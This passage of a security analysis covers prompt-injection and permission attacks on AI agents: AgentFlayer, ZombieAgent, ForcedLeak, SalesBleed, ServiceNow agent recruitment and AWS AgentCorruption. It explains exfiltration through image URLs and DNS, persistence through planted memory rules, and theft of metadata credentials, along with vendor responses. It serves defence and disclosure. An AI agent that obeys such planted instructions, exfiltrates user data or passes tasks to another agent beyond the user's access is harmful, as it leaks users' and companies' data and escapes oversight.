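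New scopes were concentrated in a few products. Slack went from 1 scope to 34, Brex added 16, and Dropbox added 8. If PromptArmor counted scopes the same way in its total, these three products account for 57 of the 86 new scopes.

PromptArmor describes the 2,517 connectors in its sample as already live, but its own directory counts add up to 1,442 in early May and 2,468 at the end of June. Many of the connectors probably joined partway through and had less time to change. If so, 37% understates the chance that a connector installed at the start would change within six weeks.

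The "nine minutes" in the title is harder to reproduce. One change every nine minutes for six weeks would be 6,720 changes, but the table's categories sum to 3,937, or about one every 15 minutes. PromptArmor doesn't explain the difference.

### Why approval at installation does not cover later changes

When an employee connects a service, she approves scopes. The connector supplies the list of tools, and its vendor can change that list. A new tool needs no new consent if an approved scope covers it. For instance, Microsoft's Files.ReadWrite.All scope permits creating, updating and deleting files. A connector that used this scope only to create files could add a delete tool without Microsoft asking for consent again.

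Tool descriptions and instructions influence when the model uses a tool and what it sends, even though they don't involve OAuth. ChatGPT recently added a field that lets a connector write instructions directly into the model's context. PromptArmor found no connectors using it in early May and 283 by the end of June. One of them, Aleph, tells the agent to submit feedback whenever a tool gives poor results, which PromptArmor notes could include sensitive data from the user's work.

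A new scope normally requires fresh consent, but the person approving it may have little choice about what to include. Administrators can select Microsoft permissions in ChatGPT before they send the request, but Microsoft's confirmation screen only allows accepting or rejecting the whole request. With Claude, if a Teams tool fails because an older consent lacks a newly required read permission, the administrator has to repeat the consent procedure. Anthropic warns that this grants the connector's full current set of permissions, including any write permissions the administrator had revoked.

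Platform settings can also allow new actions without review. On OpenAI's platform, an administrator can automatically enable all new actions, automatically enable only new read actions, or hold all new actions for review. According to the whitepaper, choosing both "Read actions" and "Write actions" for an app also sets future actions to be enabled automatically. OpenAI treats custom connectors more strictly and describes administrator approval for new or modified tools.

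Anthropic blocked Microsoft write tools by default in older organisations. It plans to switch them to "Needs approval" on or after December 9, 2026, unless an administrator has chosen a setting for them or blocked the whole connector.

### AgentFlayer: from a shared document to data loss

At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, Zenity demonstrated an attack using ChatGPT's Google Drive connector. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* groups this attack with others on Microsoft, Salesforce and Google products and on the coding tool Cursor.

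The attack starts with a document that looks ordinary but contains hidden instructions. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* describes them as white text in font size 1, which a person would overlook but the model reads like any other text. The attacker shares the document with the victim through Google Drive or gets the victim to upload it to ChatGPT.

The victim then asks for something harmless, such as a summary. ChatGPT reads the hidden instructions and searches the victim's Drive for API keys, credentials and confidential documents. According to Cybersecurity News' *ChatGPT "0-Click" Connectors Vulnerability*, ChatGPT then puts what it found into an image's web address. Displaying the image sends a request to that address, and the attacker reads the data from the request.

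Zenity calls this a "0click" attack, but accounts differ on how much the victim has to do. Hackread's *AgentFlayer 0-click exploit abuses ChatGPT Connectors to Steal 3rd-party app data* describes a victim who uploads the file, while The Decoder reports that sharing it was enough. In both accounts, the attack works only if ChatGPT reads the document. "Zero-click" is fair in that the victim never has to click a malicious link or approve the theft.

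OpenAI already checked image addresses before displaying the images, but Zenity's researchers got around the check. OpenAI later restricted how ChatGPT handles links more generally. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that ChatGPT could then open a web address only exactly as someone had supplied it. This prevented an attacker from having ChatGPT attach stolen text to an address.

### ZombieAgent: instructions that outlast the conversation

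In January 2026, the network security company Radware published a way around the rule that stops ChatGPT from altering web addresses. Radware researcher Zvika Babo gave ChatGPT a set of complete addresses, each standing for one character, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening them in order. The instructions arrived in an email and took effect when the user asked ChatGPT to do anything with Gmail. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's company had nothing unusual to record on its own network.

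Babo also made the attack persist. ChatGPT has a memory feature that stores facts about the user for later conversations. OpenAI had tried to keep memory separate from connectors. Once ChatGPT used a connector in a chat, it could not use memory in that chat, and it could not open an attacker's address taken from memory. But OpenAI had not stopped ChatGPT from reading memory first and using a connector afterwards.

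The persistent version therefore starts with a file. When the user shares it with ChatGPT, hidden instructions in the file cause ChatGPT to save two rules to memory. The first is to look up an email with a particular subject every time the user sends a message, and follow the instructions in it. The second is to save any sensitive information the user mentions. From then on, ChatGPT carries out the attacker's task before it answers, even in a new chat. Deleting the original conversation wouldn't remove the rules, because they are stored in memory.

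This arrangement also gets around the ban on opening URLs from memory, because memory only refers to the email that contains them. The attacker could probably also change the task by sending another email with the same subject, though Radware doesn't report testing this.

Another version of the attack spreads by having ChatGPT collect addresses from the victim's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which emails the same instructions to each address. Babo also altered a medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory so that it gave harmful advice, an attack that doesn't require a way to send data out.

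Radware reported the problem on September 26, 2025. Three days later, it told OpenAI's bug-report service that an improved version of the attack worked every time, but didn't give the number of trials. OpenAI fixed the problem on December 16, 81 days after the first report. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, ChatGPT may now open links from emails only under narrow conditions, such as when they appear in a well-known public index. This blocks the attack's route for sending data out. Radware doesn't report whether an attacker can still use a shared file to write rules into ChatGPT's memory.

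| | AgentFlayer | ZombieAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A document shared through Drive or uploaded | An email, or a shared file for the persistent version |
| Credential used | ChatGPT's existing access to the victim's Drive | ChatGPT's existing access to the victim's Gmail |
| Path | Drive to the attacker's server | Gmail to the attacker's server, by way of memory in the persistent version |
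| Shown in practice | Search of Drive and loss of data | Theft from Gmail, rules that persist in memory, collection of addresses |
| Inferred | Use of stolen keys in other services | The same attack through Slack, Teams or Jira, and spread through a whole company |

Unlike Lasso's support-ticket scenario, neither demonstration moved from one business application into another. AgentFlayer comes closest, because an API key found in Drive may give access to a cloud account or a code repository. Zenity's August 2026 attacks went through browser agents, so connector permissions offer little protection against them.

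### How the vendors' safeguards hold up

Vendors' first argument for the safety of connectors is permission mirroring, which limits a connector to what the signed-in user can do. LaunchNotes, which offers a connector for its product-announcement software, says a manipulated prompt can't do anything that user couldn't do by hand. This is true, and it prevents an attacker who controls one employee's assistant from reading the whole company's files. But AgentFlayer needed only files that the victim could open, and an executive's or administrator's access may include most of what an attacker wants.

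Administrators could not have stopped either theft by blocking every write action on the Drive and Gmail connectors, because the attacks used the connectors only to read data. The data left through an image and through links, which are features of ChatGPT itself. A company could have disconnected the services, but only OpenAI could change how ChatGPT handled links.

OpenAI now lets enterprise administrators restrict the values that ChatGPT may pass to a tool, for example so that it can search only mail from approved senders. This should keep an attacker's email from reaching the model, unless the attacker can write from an approved address. It also prevents ChatGPT from helping to answer new customers, whose addresses haven't been approved yet.

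Like write controls, a confirmation prompt before sending mail does not stop data from leaving through a link. "Always ask" would have made ChatGPT ask before reading the mailbox, but the user had just requested that and would have had little reason to refuse. Confirmations are more useful against an attack that forwards a message or shares a file, if the user reads the prompt and notices the wrong recipient.

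In the vendors' favour, both demonstrations date from 2025, OpenAI has responded to both, and neither targeted Claude. OpenAI says that training its models to put trusted instructions first has made them measurably more resistant to prompt injection. But it also says in its guide for administrators that its safeguards "do not eliminate" the risk. ZombieAgent, for example, bypassed a rule OpenAI had introduced to stop the same kind of theft.

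Some of the remaining confirmation prompts are becoming optional. In organisations that added Claude's Microsoft 365 connector before November 9, 2026, users had to confirm every use of 11 tools, including those that send mail and post in Teams. Administrators can now lift that requirement for individual tools, and Anthropic plans to remove it entirely on or after December 9. If an administrator and a user both choose "Always allow" for forwarding mail, Claude can forward a message on a stranger's instructions without asking anyone to confirm.

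## Agents inside business software: Salesforce and ServiceNow

Claude and ChatGPT start with no access to a company's records and gain some with each connector. Vendors of business software also build agents into their own products, which already hold the records. Salesforce, which makes customer relationship management (CRM) software for tracking customers and sales, sells an agent platform called Agentforce. ServiceNow, which makes software for running IT help desks and similar services, sells Now Assist.

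Much of the text in these products comes from outsiders. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, for instance, turns submissions of a form on a company's public website into leads, which are records of possible customers. A stranger can therefore write into the sales database without an account. The sales team's job includes following up on leads, so someone will probably ask the agent about the new record.

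### Whose permissions the agent uses

Unlike a personal assistant, an agent that answers anonymous website visitors has no employee whose permissions it can use, so the company has to give it its own account. This account is a shared service identity, which means everyone who talks to the agent acts through it. Companies also use shared identities for agents that run in the background or serve a whole team, as Claude Tag does.

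If a trainee who can see only the customers in her own region asks an agent about a lead that contains hidden instructions, the attacker's reach depends on the agent's permissions. An agent running with her permissions can expose that region's records at most. An agent running under a shared account that can read every customer record can expose them all, even though the trainee couldn't see them herself. The database's log may then show only the agent's account, so investigators would need another log to identify whose request triggered the attack. However, an administrator can restrict a shared account's permissions below those of any employee.

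ServiceNow's Now Assist agents run by default with the privileges of whoever started the conversation, according to AppOmni, which sells security for SaaS applications. AppOmni's attack on ServiceNow depended on that default, which gave the agent the privileges of an employee who was an administrator.

### ForcedLeak

In September 2025, the AI security company Noma published an attack on Agentforce that it called ForcedLeak. Noma's researchers first asked Agentforce questions unrelated to Salesforce data. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, Agentforce answered them, which suggested that it might also follow instructions outside its job.

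Noma then put instructions in the Description field of a Web-to-Lead form. According to The Hacker News (2025), when an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead, the agent also carried out the hidden instructions. It used its existing access to look up other leads' email addresses and put them in the web address of an image, the same method AgentFlayer used to send data out of ChatGPT.

Salesforce's Content Security Policy, a list of domains from which the browser may load images and other content, should have blocked an attacker's server. But the list included a domain whose registration had expired (Dataconomy, 2025). The researchers bought it for about $5, and the lead data then arrived in their server logs (Willison, 2025, *ForcedLeak*).

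Noma extracted email addresses in its test. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* lists much more data as at risk, including contact details, sales pipelines and internal communications, but Noma didn't show that all of it could be stolen.

According to Salesforce Ben, Noma sent Salesforce its report on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it on July 31. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain. On September 8, six weeks after the report, it also began enforcing Trusted URLs, a list of outside domains that each customer's administrator approves. Agents may no longer produce links to any other domain. Administrators had to add every domain their agents needed or risk disrupting the service, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*.

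Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives ForcedLeak a critical severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce announced that it had released patches but would not say whether anyone had abused the flaw, according to a copy of The Register's report hosted by updategamers (2025).

Salesforce's *Security Advisories* records that in August 2025, while Noma's report was open, Salesforce began requiring confirmation for ten Agentforce actions, including resetting a password and cancelling an order, to reduce the risk from prompt injection. Salesforce called the change proactive. The advisories do not mention ForcedLeak by name, and the change would not have stopped it, because ForcedLeak only read records and displayed an image.

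Salesforce's fixes blocked the route used to send data out, but strangers could still submit text that the agent would read. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (OECD, April 2026) reported that Capsule Security had again extracted data from Agentforce through a public form, and had done the same with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both vendors patched their products.

### SalesBleed

Zenity, the firm behind AgentFlayer, published three further problems in Agentforce on September 24, 2026, under the name SalesBleed. The attack again began with a Web-to-Lead form. Antipov (2026) points out in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the planted text stayed in the leads table, so every new request about that lead gave it another chance to work.

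Zenity's instructions had the agent collect company names, deal sizes and email addresses. Some of this data came from accounts, the records of companies that the business deals with, as well as from leads. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that the researchers said they could have asked for anything the agent's record-query tool could reach. In a typical setup, that would include contacts.

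To get the data out, Zenity had to bypass Trusted URLs, the protection Salesforce enforced after ForcedLeak. Antipov reports that the filter mishandled certain domain endings and character sequences, so it let through addresses it should have removed. The agent put the stolen data into one of these addresses and presented the address as an image.

Poireault describes the data as leaving through DNS, the domain name system, which is the directory a browser uses to find the machine behind a web address. When the browser looks up a name for the first time, the query normally reaches a name server run for the domain's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore put stolen text at the front of the name and read it from the query, even if the browser never fetches a page or an image. Antipov describes an ordinary image request, which is consistent with Poireault's account because loading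 an image starts with a DNS lookup. In some cases, the data had already left when Agentforce showed the employee a message that security policy had blocked the content.

The other two problems involved Slack, which automatically visits links in messages to build previews. If Agentforce posted a link with CRM data in its URL, Slack's request sent the data to the attacker without anyone clicking.

Agentforce also had an action that could reply in Slack threads without asking the user or clearly showing who had triggered the message. An outsider could use a poisoned lead to send phishing messages to staff under the agent's name. Lasso had described a similar attack on a custom support agent, and Zenity confirmed it in a widely sold product.

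Reports disagree about whose permissions the agent used in SalesBleed. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, a Japanese news report, says the agent used its own permissions, which covered both leads and accounts in Zenity's test environment. Antipov says the agent could reach only what the employee's rights allowed. Both limits may have applied, since an agent needs a suitable tool as well as permission to read the record. The difference would matter a great deal to the trainee's company, but the two reports don't settle it. In Slack, the staff saw only the agent's name, regardless of which account had read the CRM records.

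Zenity reported the problems on June 1, 2026, and Salesforce fixed them in stages:

| Fix | Date |
|---|---|
| Trusted URLs bypass closed | August 18 according to Poireault; August 19 is the date of confirmation according to Antipov and 三村 |
| Slack messages show who triggered them | Confirmed August 20 |
| Slack posts require the user's approval by default | Confirmed September 21 |

The last fix came 112 days after the report and three days before publication. Salesforce had written in August 2025 that it was applying confirmation to "all Agentforce Standard actions". The Slack reply action was also part of a standard set, but it still did not require confirmation when Zenity tested it. Salesforce may have added the action after that statement, or may not have counted it as a standard action.

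Salesforce does not appear to have published a severity rating for SalesBleed. 三村 reports that the flaws have no CVE number, the usual public identifier for a vulnerability, and that there is no evidence of real-world exploitation in public material.

### How one ServiceNow agent enlisted another

The ServiceNow attack came from someone with an ordinary account inside the company. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, calls it second-order prompt injection. One user stores the instructions in a record, and they take effect later when another user's agent reads the record.

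Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One summarised and categorised help-desk tickets, and the other could read, create and update records across a large group of tables. He then created a low-privileged user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's.

That user filed a ticket containing hidden instructions. When the administrator asked the first agent to process it, the instructions told the agent to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket, with help from other agents if necessary. The first agent couldn't do this, so Now Assist found the record-management agent and passed the job to it. The attacker then opened the ticket and read the restricted text, even though ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

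Three default settings let the agents work together:

- The language models that customers could choose for Now Assist, ServiceNow's own and one from Azure OpenAI, both supported agent discovery.
- Now Assist put agents deployed to the same channel into one team automatically.
- It also marked each agent as discoverable when someone published it.

A component called the Orchestrator then searched the team for an agent suited to each task. The attack also required that the tools could act without a person's approval. According to AppOmni, this depends on how customers configure each tool. A separate system setting can force an agent to run all its tools autonomously, but ServiceNow leaves it off by default.

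TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* describes low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones. In Costello's test, however, both agents ran with the administrator's privileges and differed only in their tools. The attacker was the one with low privileges. If an ordinary user without access to the restricted ticket had been running the agents, the second agent shouldn't have been able to read it either. An attacker therefore gains most by planting text where a highly privileged user's agent will read it.

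In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role, which would let the attacker return later without the agent. He also got an agent to email out the contents of records where the ServiceNow installation could send email.

ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated the product's documentation to explain it. Costello agreed that this "isn't a bug in the AI", as The Hacker News (2025) quotes him, but he called the discovery alarming because the default options produced the behaviour. In ServiceNow's defence, customers can change every setting involved, but AppOmni notes that many administrators don't know the discovery components exist. A note in the documentation does little to help them because they have no reason to look for it. AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors for this kind of attack, recommends requiring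 human approval for powerful tools and putting agents with different duties in separate teams.

### How far the attacks crossed

None of the three attacks took control of an account at another software company. SalesBleed, which involved Slack, came closest, but Salesforce has owned Slack since 2021. The last row of the table is inferred from what the agents and integrations can do.

| | ForcedLeak | SalesBleed | Now Assist |
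|---|---|---|---|
| Services the agent acted in | Salesforce | Salesforce and Slack | ServiceNow |
| Where the data went | A domain the researchers had bought | An attacker's server, directly or through Slack's link preview | The attacker's own ticket, or an outside mailbox |
| Reached another vendor's service | No | No | No, apart from the delivery of email |
| What could carry it further | An outside agent that reads leads and has other connectors | Phishing for logins, or Slack channels shared with other companies | Another agent on the team with a tool for an outside service |

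Slack is a plausible next step for an attack on Salesforce. Salesforce's *Agentforce in Slack* says that every new Salesforce customer environment now includes Slack, and that agents can post in public channels and threads. A phishing message from a familiar company agent could send an employee to a fake login page for a cloud account or ask her to approve a malicious application. NHIMG, a group that tracks attacks on machine identities, lists a demonstration in which agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio presented such approval requests and forwarded the stolen tokens. Thieves had used tokens stolen from the chat product Drift to enter Salesforce in August 2025.

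Integrations with outside agents could remove the need for phishing. Salesforce (2026) announced a partnership with Anthropic in August that lets sales staff work with Salesforce records from inside Claude. The underlying system gives any agent access to a company's data and workflows through MCP servers and other interfaces. An employee might ask Claude about a poisoned lead while her Gmail and Google Drive are also connected. The stranger's text in that lead would then reach an agent that can act in Google's services, whereas Agentforce did not act in them in either attack. Salesforce's Trusted URLs list controls the links that Agentforce produces, so it would not necessarily stop Claude from sending the data out through Gmail.

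## From one public agent to a whole cloud account: Amazon and Google

In the attacks on Salesforce and ServiceNow, the agent carried out every step inside the product and the attacker collected the result. An agent that a company runs in its own cloud account also has the temporary credentials of its execution role. An attacker who steals them can call the cloud provider's services directly from another computer, without going through the agent.

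On October 8, 2026, Zenity published AgentCorruption, an attack of this kind on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running AI agents. According to *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), one message to a publicly reachable agent was enough to obtain its AWS credentials. Those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and AWS region (a group of data centres in one part of the world).

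### How AgentCore agents are set up

Suppose a retailer runs three agents in one region. A public chatbot answers customers' questions, a second answers staff questions about pay, and a third files invoices in an outside accounting service. AgentCore runs each session in its own microVM, a small virtual machine meant to keep sessions apart. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* describes the services around these microVMs. A memory store holds conversation history, user preferences and facts the agent has learned, and a code interpreter with its own role runs code the agent writes.

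The invoice agent also needs credentials for the accounting service. AgentCore's Identity component manages access to outside services through API keys and OAuth, according to Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack*. The retailer's AWS account therefore contains both the retailer's own data and keys to other companies' services.

### The metadata service

A program running in a cloud needs credentials to call the cloud's other services. Cloud providers supply them through a metadata service, which the program can reach from inside its virtual machine at a fixed address (169.254.169.254 on AWS). The program requests the credentials for its role, receives a temporary set, and requests new ones before they expire. Developers therefore don't have to write a permanent key into the program, where anyone who copied the code would get the key too.

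On EC2, AWS's ordinary virtual servers, this is the Instance Metadata Service (IMDS). AgentCore has an equivalent for its microVMs, which AWS says in its security guidance "provides execution role credentials to any code running in the VM". The caller needs no password because the service treats any request from inside the machine as coming from the right program.

That proof fails when a program inside the machine makes requests on behalf of strangers. Web applications have had this problem, called server-side request forgery, for years. If an application fetches any address a visitor types in, the visitor can enter the metadata address and read the reply. Cornelißen notes that only the first step of AgentCorruption is new, because a sentence in a chat can now start an attack that cloud teams already know.

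The original version of IMDS answers any simple request. IMDSv2 requires the caller to first obtain a session token and attach it to later requests. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) explains that obtaining the token takes a different type of request from the one that loads a web page. An attacker who controls only the address that an application fetches usually can't get the token. An agent sometimes can, because its tools may let the model choose the type of request or run shell commands. IMDSv2 therefore makes the attack harder but doesn't put the credentials out of the agent's reach.

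A test by the blog haitmg.pl shows both effects. In a sandboxed AgentCore environment, the metadata service refused the old kind of request, but the address that issues session tokens still answered. Lookups of outside websites failed in the same test, so the environment could reach the metadata service even without internet access. This matches AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which states that the service works the same way in every network mode.

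### One message to a public agent

Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with the Strands toolkit and gave it the toolkit's standard tool for making web requests. They asked the agent in the chat to fetch the metadata and send it to their server, and it did. A tool for running shell commands worked equally well. "The isolation failure is at the platform level, not the tool level," Zenity wrote in a passage Cornelißen quotes.

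The attacker typed this request directly, so it was not an indirect prompt injection. A customer-service chatbot has to accept messages from strangers, and this one let anyone who wrote to it use its permissions. An internal agent that reads outside email or web pages could presumably receive the same request indirectly, but the published attack chain starts with a chat message.

Cornelißen describes the test without naming the model or giving a success rate. Another model might refuse, especially if its developer has trained it to treat the metadata address as suspicious. Zenity wrote the agent itself, so the test shows how the platform behaved but not how many companies had deployed a chatbot that would comply. The agent also needed a tool that could reach arbitrary addresses, so a chatbot that could only look up orders in one database could not have sent the request.

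The credentials also worked outside AgentCore, so the researchers could continue from their own computer, where no model could refuse their requests and no chat filter would check them. The theft might still be detectable in AWS's logs. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* treats a role's first call to an AWS service it doesn't normally use as strong evidence of theft.

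### What the default role exposed

An AWS permission specifies an action and the resources it applies to. An administrator can name one memory store, or put an asterisk in place of the name to cover all of them. According to Zenity, the execution role that AgentCore agents received by default covered AgentCore resources across the whole region, not just those of the agent using it.

The table follows Cornelißen's account of what the researchers did with each permission.

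| Permission in the default role | What it exposed |
|---|---|
| List log groups (DescribeLogGroups) | The identifiers of every agent and memory store in the region |
| Read all container repositories | The packaged software of every agent, including source code and anything else stored in the package |
| Call any agent (InvokeAgentRuntime) | Internal agents that the company never meant to make public |
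| List actors, sessions and events (ListActors, ListSessions, ListEvents) | Private conversations of all users |
| Create and delete events (CreateEvent, DeleteEvent) | Conversation history and long-term memory, which the attacker could change |
| Read stored secrets (GetSecretValue, GetResourceApiKey) | API keys and OAuth secrets for connected services |

The first permission only returns the names of logs, but those names revealed the identifiers an attacker needs to call agents or read their memory. An administrator who reviewed the permissions one at a time could easily have approved this one because it looks harmless.

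At the retailer, a stranger chatting with the public bot could have read what staff had asked the pay agent, downloaded the invoice agent's code, and called the invoice agent directly. This would have worked even if both internal agents had perfect defences against prompt injection, because the stranger would have been using AWS's own interfaces with valid credentials.

The shared role also makes every public agent a risk to all the others. Suppose a company has five public agents in a region, and a determined attacker has an independent 10% chance of compromising each one. The chance of compromising at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If each agent's role is limited to its own resources, that figure covers only the public agents. Under the old default role, it is also the chance that the attacker compromises the pay agent, which outsiders can't contact.

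AWS had already built finer controls. Its *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon Bedrock Agentcore* shows that an administrator can restrict who reads a stored event by session or by "actor", meaning the person or agent taking part in the conversation. The entry for creating events lists the same two conditions. The researchers could list conversations across all users and sessions, so the default role evidently didn't apply such limits.

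### Instructions left in another agent's memory

Stolen role credentials expire within hours. To keep access for longer, Zenity's researchers wrote entries into the long-term memory of other agents, instructing each one to open an attacker-controlled address before every answer and follow the instructions there. The attacker could then change those instructions at any time without accessing AWS again. Spcnet.it reports that the planted instructions kept forwarding later conversations to the attacker.

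ZombieAgent used ChatGPT's memory in a similar way, but it first had to get the model to save the rules. With AgentCore, the researchers wrote directly to the memory store, so the affected agent could not refuse. Its users would have kept talking to what looked like the company's usual agent. Replacing the stolen credentials or fixing the public chatbot would not have helped them unless someone also found and deleted the planted entries.

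### Keys to services outside AWS

The attack so far stayed inside one company's AWS account, but the stored secrets could have extended it to third-party services. In its security guidance, AWS recommends AgentCore Identity for all access to such services, including Slack, GitHub and Zoom. This is sensible because it keeps keys out of source code and logs. However, it also means that AWS permissions control access to the keys, and the default role had permission to retrieve them.

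Zenity retrieved API keys and OAuth secrets, according to Cornelißen. Spcnet.it adds that the researchers could reach keys and tokens in other agents' environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. Neither account describes Zenity using these credentials to enter Slack, GitHub or any other outside service, so the move from AWS into such services remains an inference.

The strength of that inference depends on the type of credential. An API key or an OAuth access token usually works for whoever holds it, unless the service accepts it only from certain network addresses. An OAuth client secret identifies an application, not a user. Some services let an application obtain access with its secret alone, but others also require a user's approval or an existing refresh token. Cornelißen mentions OAuth secrets, while Spcnet.it mentions OAuth tokens, so it is unclear from the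 two reports how much of what Zenity found could be used on its own.

An attacker might not need the keys, because the default role could call internal agents and the retailer's invoice agent already has a working connection to the accounting service. The attacker could ask that agent to retrieve or create invoices. Zenity showed that it could call internal agents, but the reports don't describe it using one to act in an outside service.

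| Step | Credential used | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From the public chat to AWS | The agent's execution role | Shown |
| To other agents' code, conversations and memory | The same role, from the attacker's computer | Shown |
| Retrieval of keys for outside services | The same role | Shown |
| Entry to an outside service with a retrieved key | An API key or OAuth credential | Inferred |
| Action in an outside service through an internal agent | The internal agent's own connection | Inferred |

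As with any stolen token, only the outside services can disable the copies, so narrowing the AWS role afterwards is not enough.

### Unit 42's finding on the starter toolkit

Researchers outside Zenity also noticed the broad roles. In April 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a study of AgentCore's starter toolkit, which helps developers deploy an agent quickly. The toolkit can create everything the agent needs, including the runtime, a memory store, a repository for its software and an execution role.

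AWS explains in its instructions for the toolkit that a developer who doesn't name a role gets one automatically, with "all required runtime permissions", and lists "Instant Setup" as the first benefit. Unit 42 found that these automatic roles used asterisks where they could have named the agent's own resources, and called the result "Agent God Mode".

SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* lists four overly broad permissions. An agent could read and change every other agent's memory, download every container image (the packaged software in a repository), call any other agent, and use any code interpreter in the account. Mitigant says it confirmed all four itself, and credits Unit 42 with demonstrating the image and memory routes.

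Code interpreters pose another danger, which Zenity's list omits. An interpreter runs code under its own role, not that of the agent calling it. According to a summary of Unit 42's article, *Cracks in the Bedrock*, a compromised agent could therefore send code to an interpreter that has more permissions than the agent has. If the retailer's finance team had an interpreter that could read its sales database, the public chatbot could have used that interpreter as a confused deputy to read the database too.

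Unit 42 started from an agent that an attacker already controlled. Zenity showed how a stranger could get that control through a chat, and extended the attack to retrieve stored secrets. The excess permissions the two teams reported overlap so much that both were probably looking at the same default role, or close versions of it.

AWS told Unit 42 that the automatic roles were not meant for production, the live systems that a company's staff and customers use. Tools normally give broad access during development, when a missing permission can delay a developer by an afternoon. But once the agent works, the developer has little reason to return to its role before launch, and the name "Instant Setup" doesn't suggest that the role still needs changing.

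Another problem with the answer is that test agents can endanger other agents. An execution role limits what its own agent can do but doesn't protect that agent from others. Even if the retailer had written careful roles for its pay and invoice agents, a prototype that an intern deployed with the toolkit in the same account and region could have read those agents' memory. To prevent this, the company would have had to keep tests in a separate account or set rules on the resources themselves to refuse outside callers.

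### Nine months of changes

Zenity reported the two problems separately, and AWS changed them at different speeds. The dates come from Zenity by way of Cornelißen.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 25, 2025 | Zenity reports that an agent can reach the metadata service |
| January 12, 2026 | Zenity reports the broad default role and what it exposes |
| February 14 | Newly deployed agents use only IMDSv2 |
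| February 25 | AWS says it is working on the cause; the default role is unchanged |
| April 12 | AWS closes the first report as "informative" |
| June 22 | Zenity checks again and finds the role's permissions unchanged |
| September 29 | Zenity finds the role much narrower |
| October 8 | Zenity publishes |

The metadata change took 51 days. AWS changed the default role between 161 and 260 days after the second report. The figure is a range because Zenity knows only that the change came between the June and September checks. By the end of September, the role could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve secrets from Secrets Manager, AWS's general store for passwords and keys. AWS had also narrowed other permissions.

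From February, a new agent was less likely to disclose its credentials, but until at least late June any leaked credentials still gave access to the whole region. Narrowing the role first would have protected customers better, because a narrow role limits the damage however the attacker obtains the credentials.

Agents deployed before these changes may still be exposed, because the February change applied to new deployments. An execution role belongs to the customer's account, so if AWS narrowed only the version it gives to new agents, older roles keep their permissions until someone edits them. Spcnet.it reports no known exploitation and found no CVE number for the chain. Without one, tools that find unpatched software can't detect the problem by CVE number, and an administrator has to inspect each role.

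### Was it expected and documented behaviour?

Eswar (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents*, treats AgentCorruption as a flaw in the service, but an AWS spokesperson told reporters that the research showed "expected and documented behavior", according to Cornelißen. This reply is much more convincing for the agent's access to the metadata service than for the breadth of the default role.

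In its documentation, AWS told customers that the metadata service works like the one on EC2, that any code in the microVM can get the role's credentials, and that they should limit the role to what the agent requires. One page of that documentation has a notice that AgentCore is still in preview, so AWS had probably described the behaviour before the product's full release. The agent's own software also has to reach the metadata service to get permission to do its work, so AWS could not simply have blocked the address, although Zenity's phrase "isolation failure" might suggest otherwise.

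The customer also contributed by giving a public chatbot a tool that could send requests to any address. Cloud providers generally work under a shared responsibility model, which AWS covers in its guidance for AgentCore. The provider secures the underlying infrastructure, and the customer is responsible for what it runs there and which permissions it grants. Under that model, the customer was responsible for the tool and the role.

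AWS's documentation was accurate, but this part of its case is weak. A reader had to know about prompt injection to see how the warning about "any code running in the VM" applied to a chatbot's visitors. A developer will think of the chatbot code she wrote and trusts, so the warning seems to have little to do with her customers. But once a language model can turn a visitor's sentence into a web request, the visitor has much of the power that the warning attributes to code.

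AWS's argument is much weaker for the default role. AWS, not the customer who accepted the default, chose the permissions that let a public chatbot read the pay agent's conversations. It presented those permissions as required, while elsewhere advising customers to grant only what an agent needs. Few customers who used the quick setup also followed that advice. AWS later removed several of the permissions, which suggests that a typical agent could run without them.

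AWS could fairly say that tightening a default is routine improvement and admits no fault. SecureW2, which is critical of the roles, also describes them as a default and not a bug. But that description doesn't settle who should have fixed the behaviour. AWS could protect every new customer with one change, while customers had to discover the problem account by account. AWS also told Zenity in February that it was working on the cause, which suggests it thought something needed fixing.

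ServiceNow gave AppOmni nearly the same answer about its own defaults, but it only updated its documentation, whereas AWS eventually changed the default role.

### Other routes to the role's credentials

AWS would have had reason to narrow the role even if no model ever followed a malicious request. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two vulnerabilities in AgentCore's software development kit that could let attackers run commands in an agent's sandbox and reach AWS credentials. These were ordinary software flaws, and they became public on September 29, the day Zenity confirmed the narrower role.

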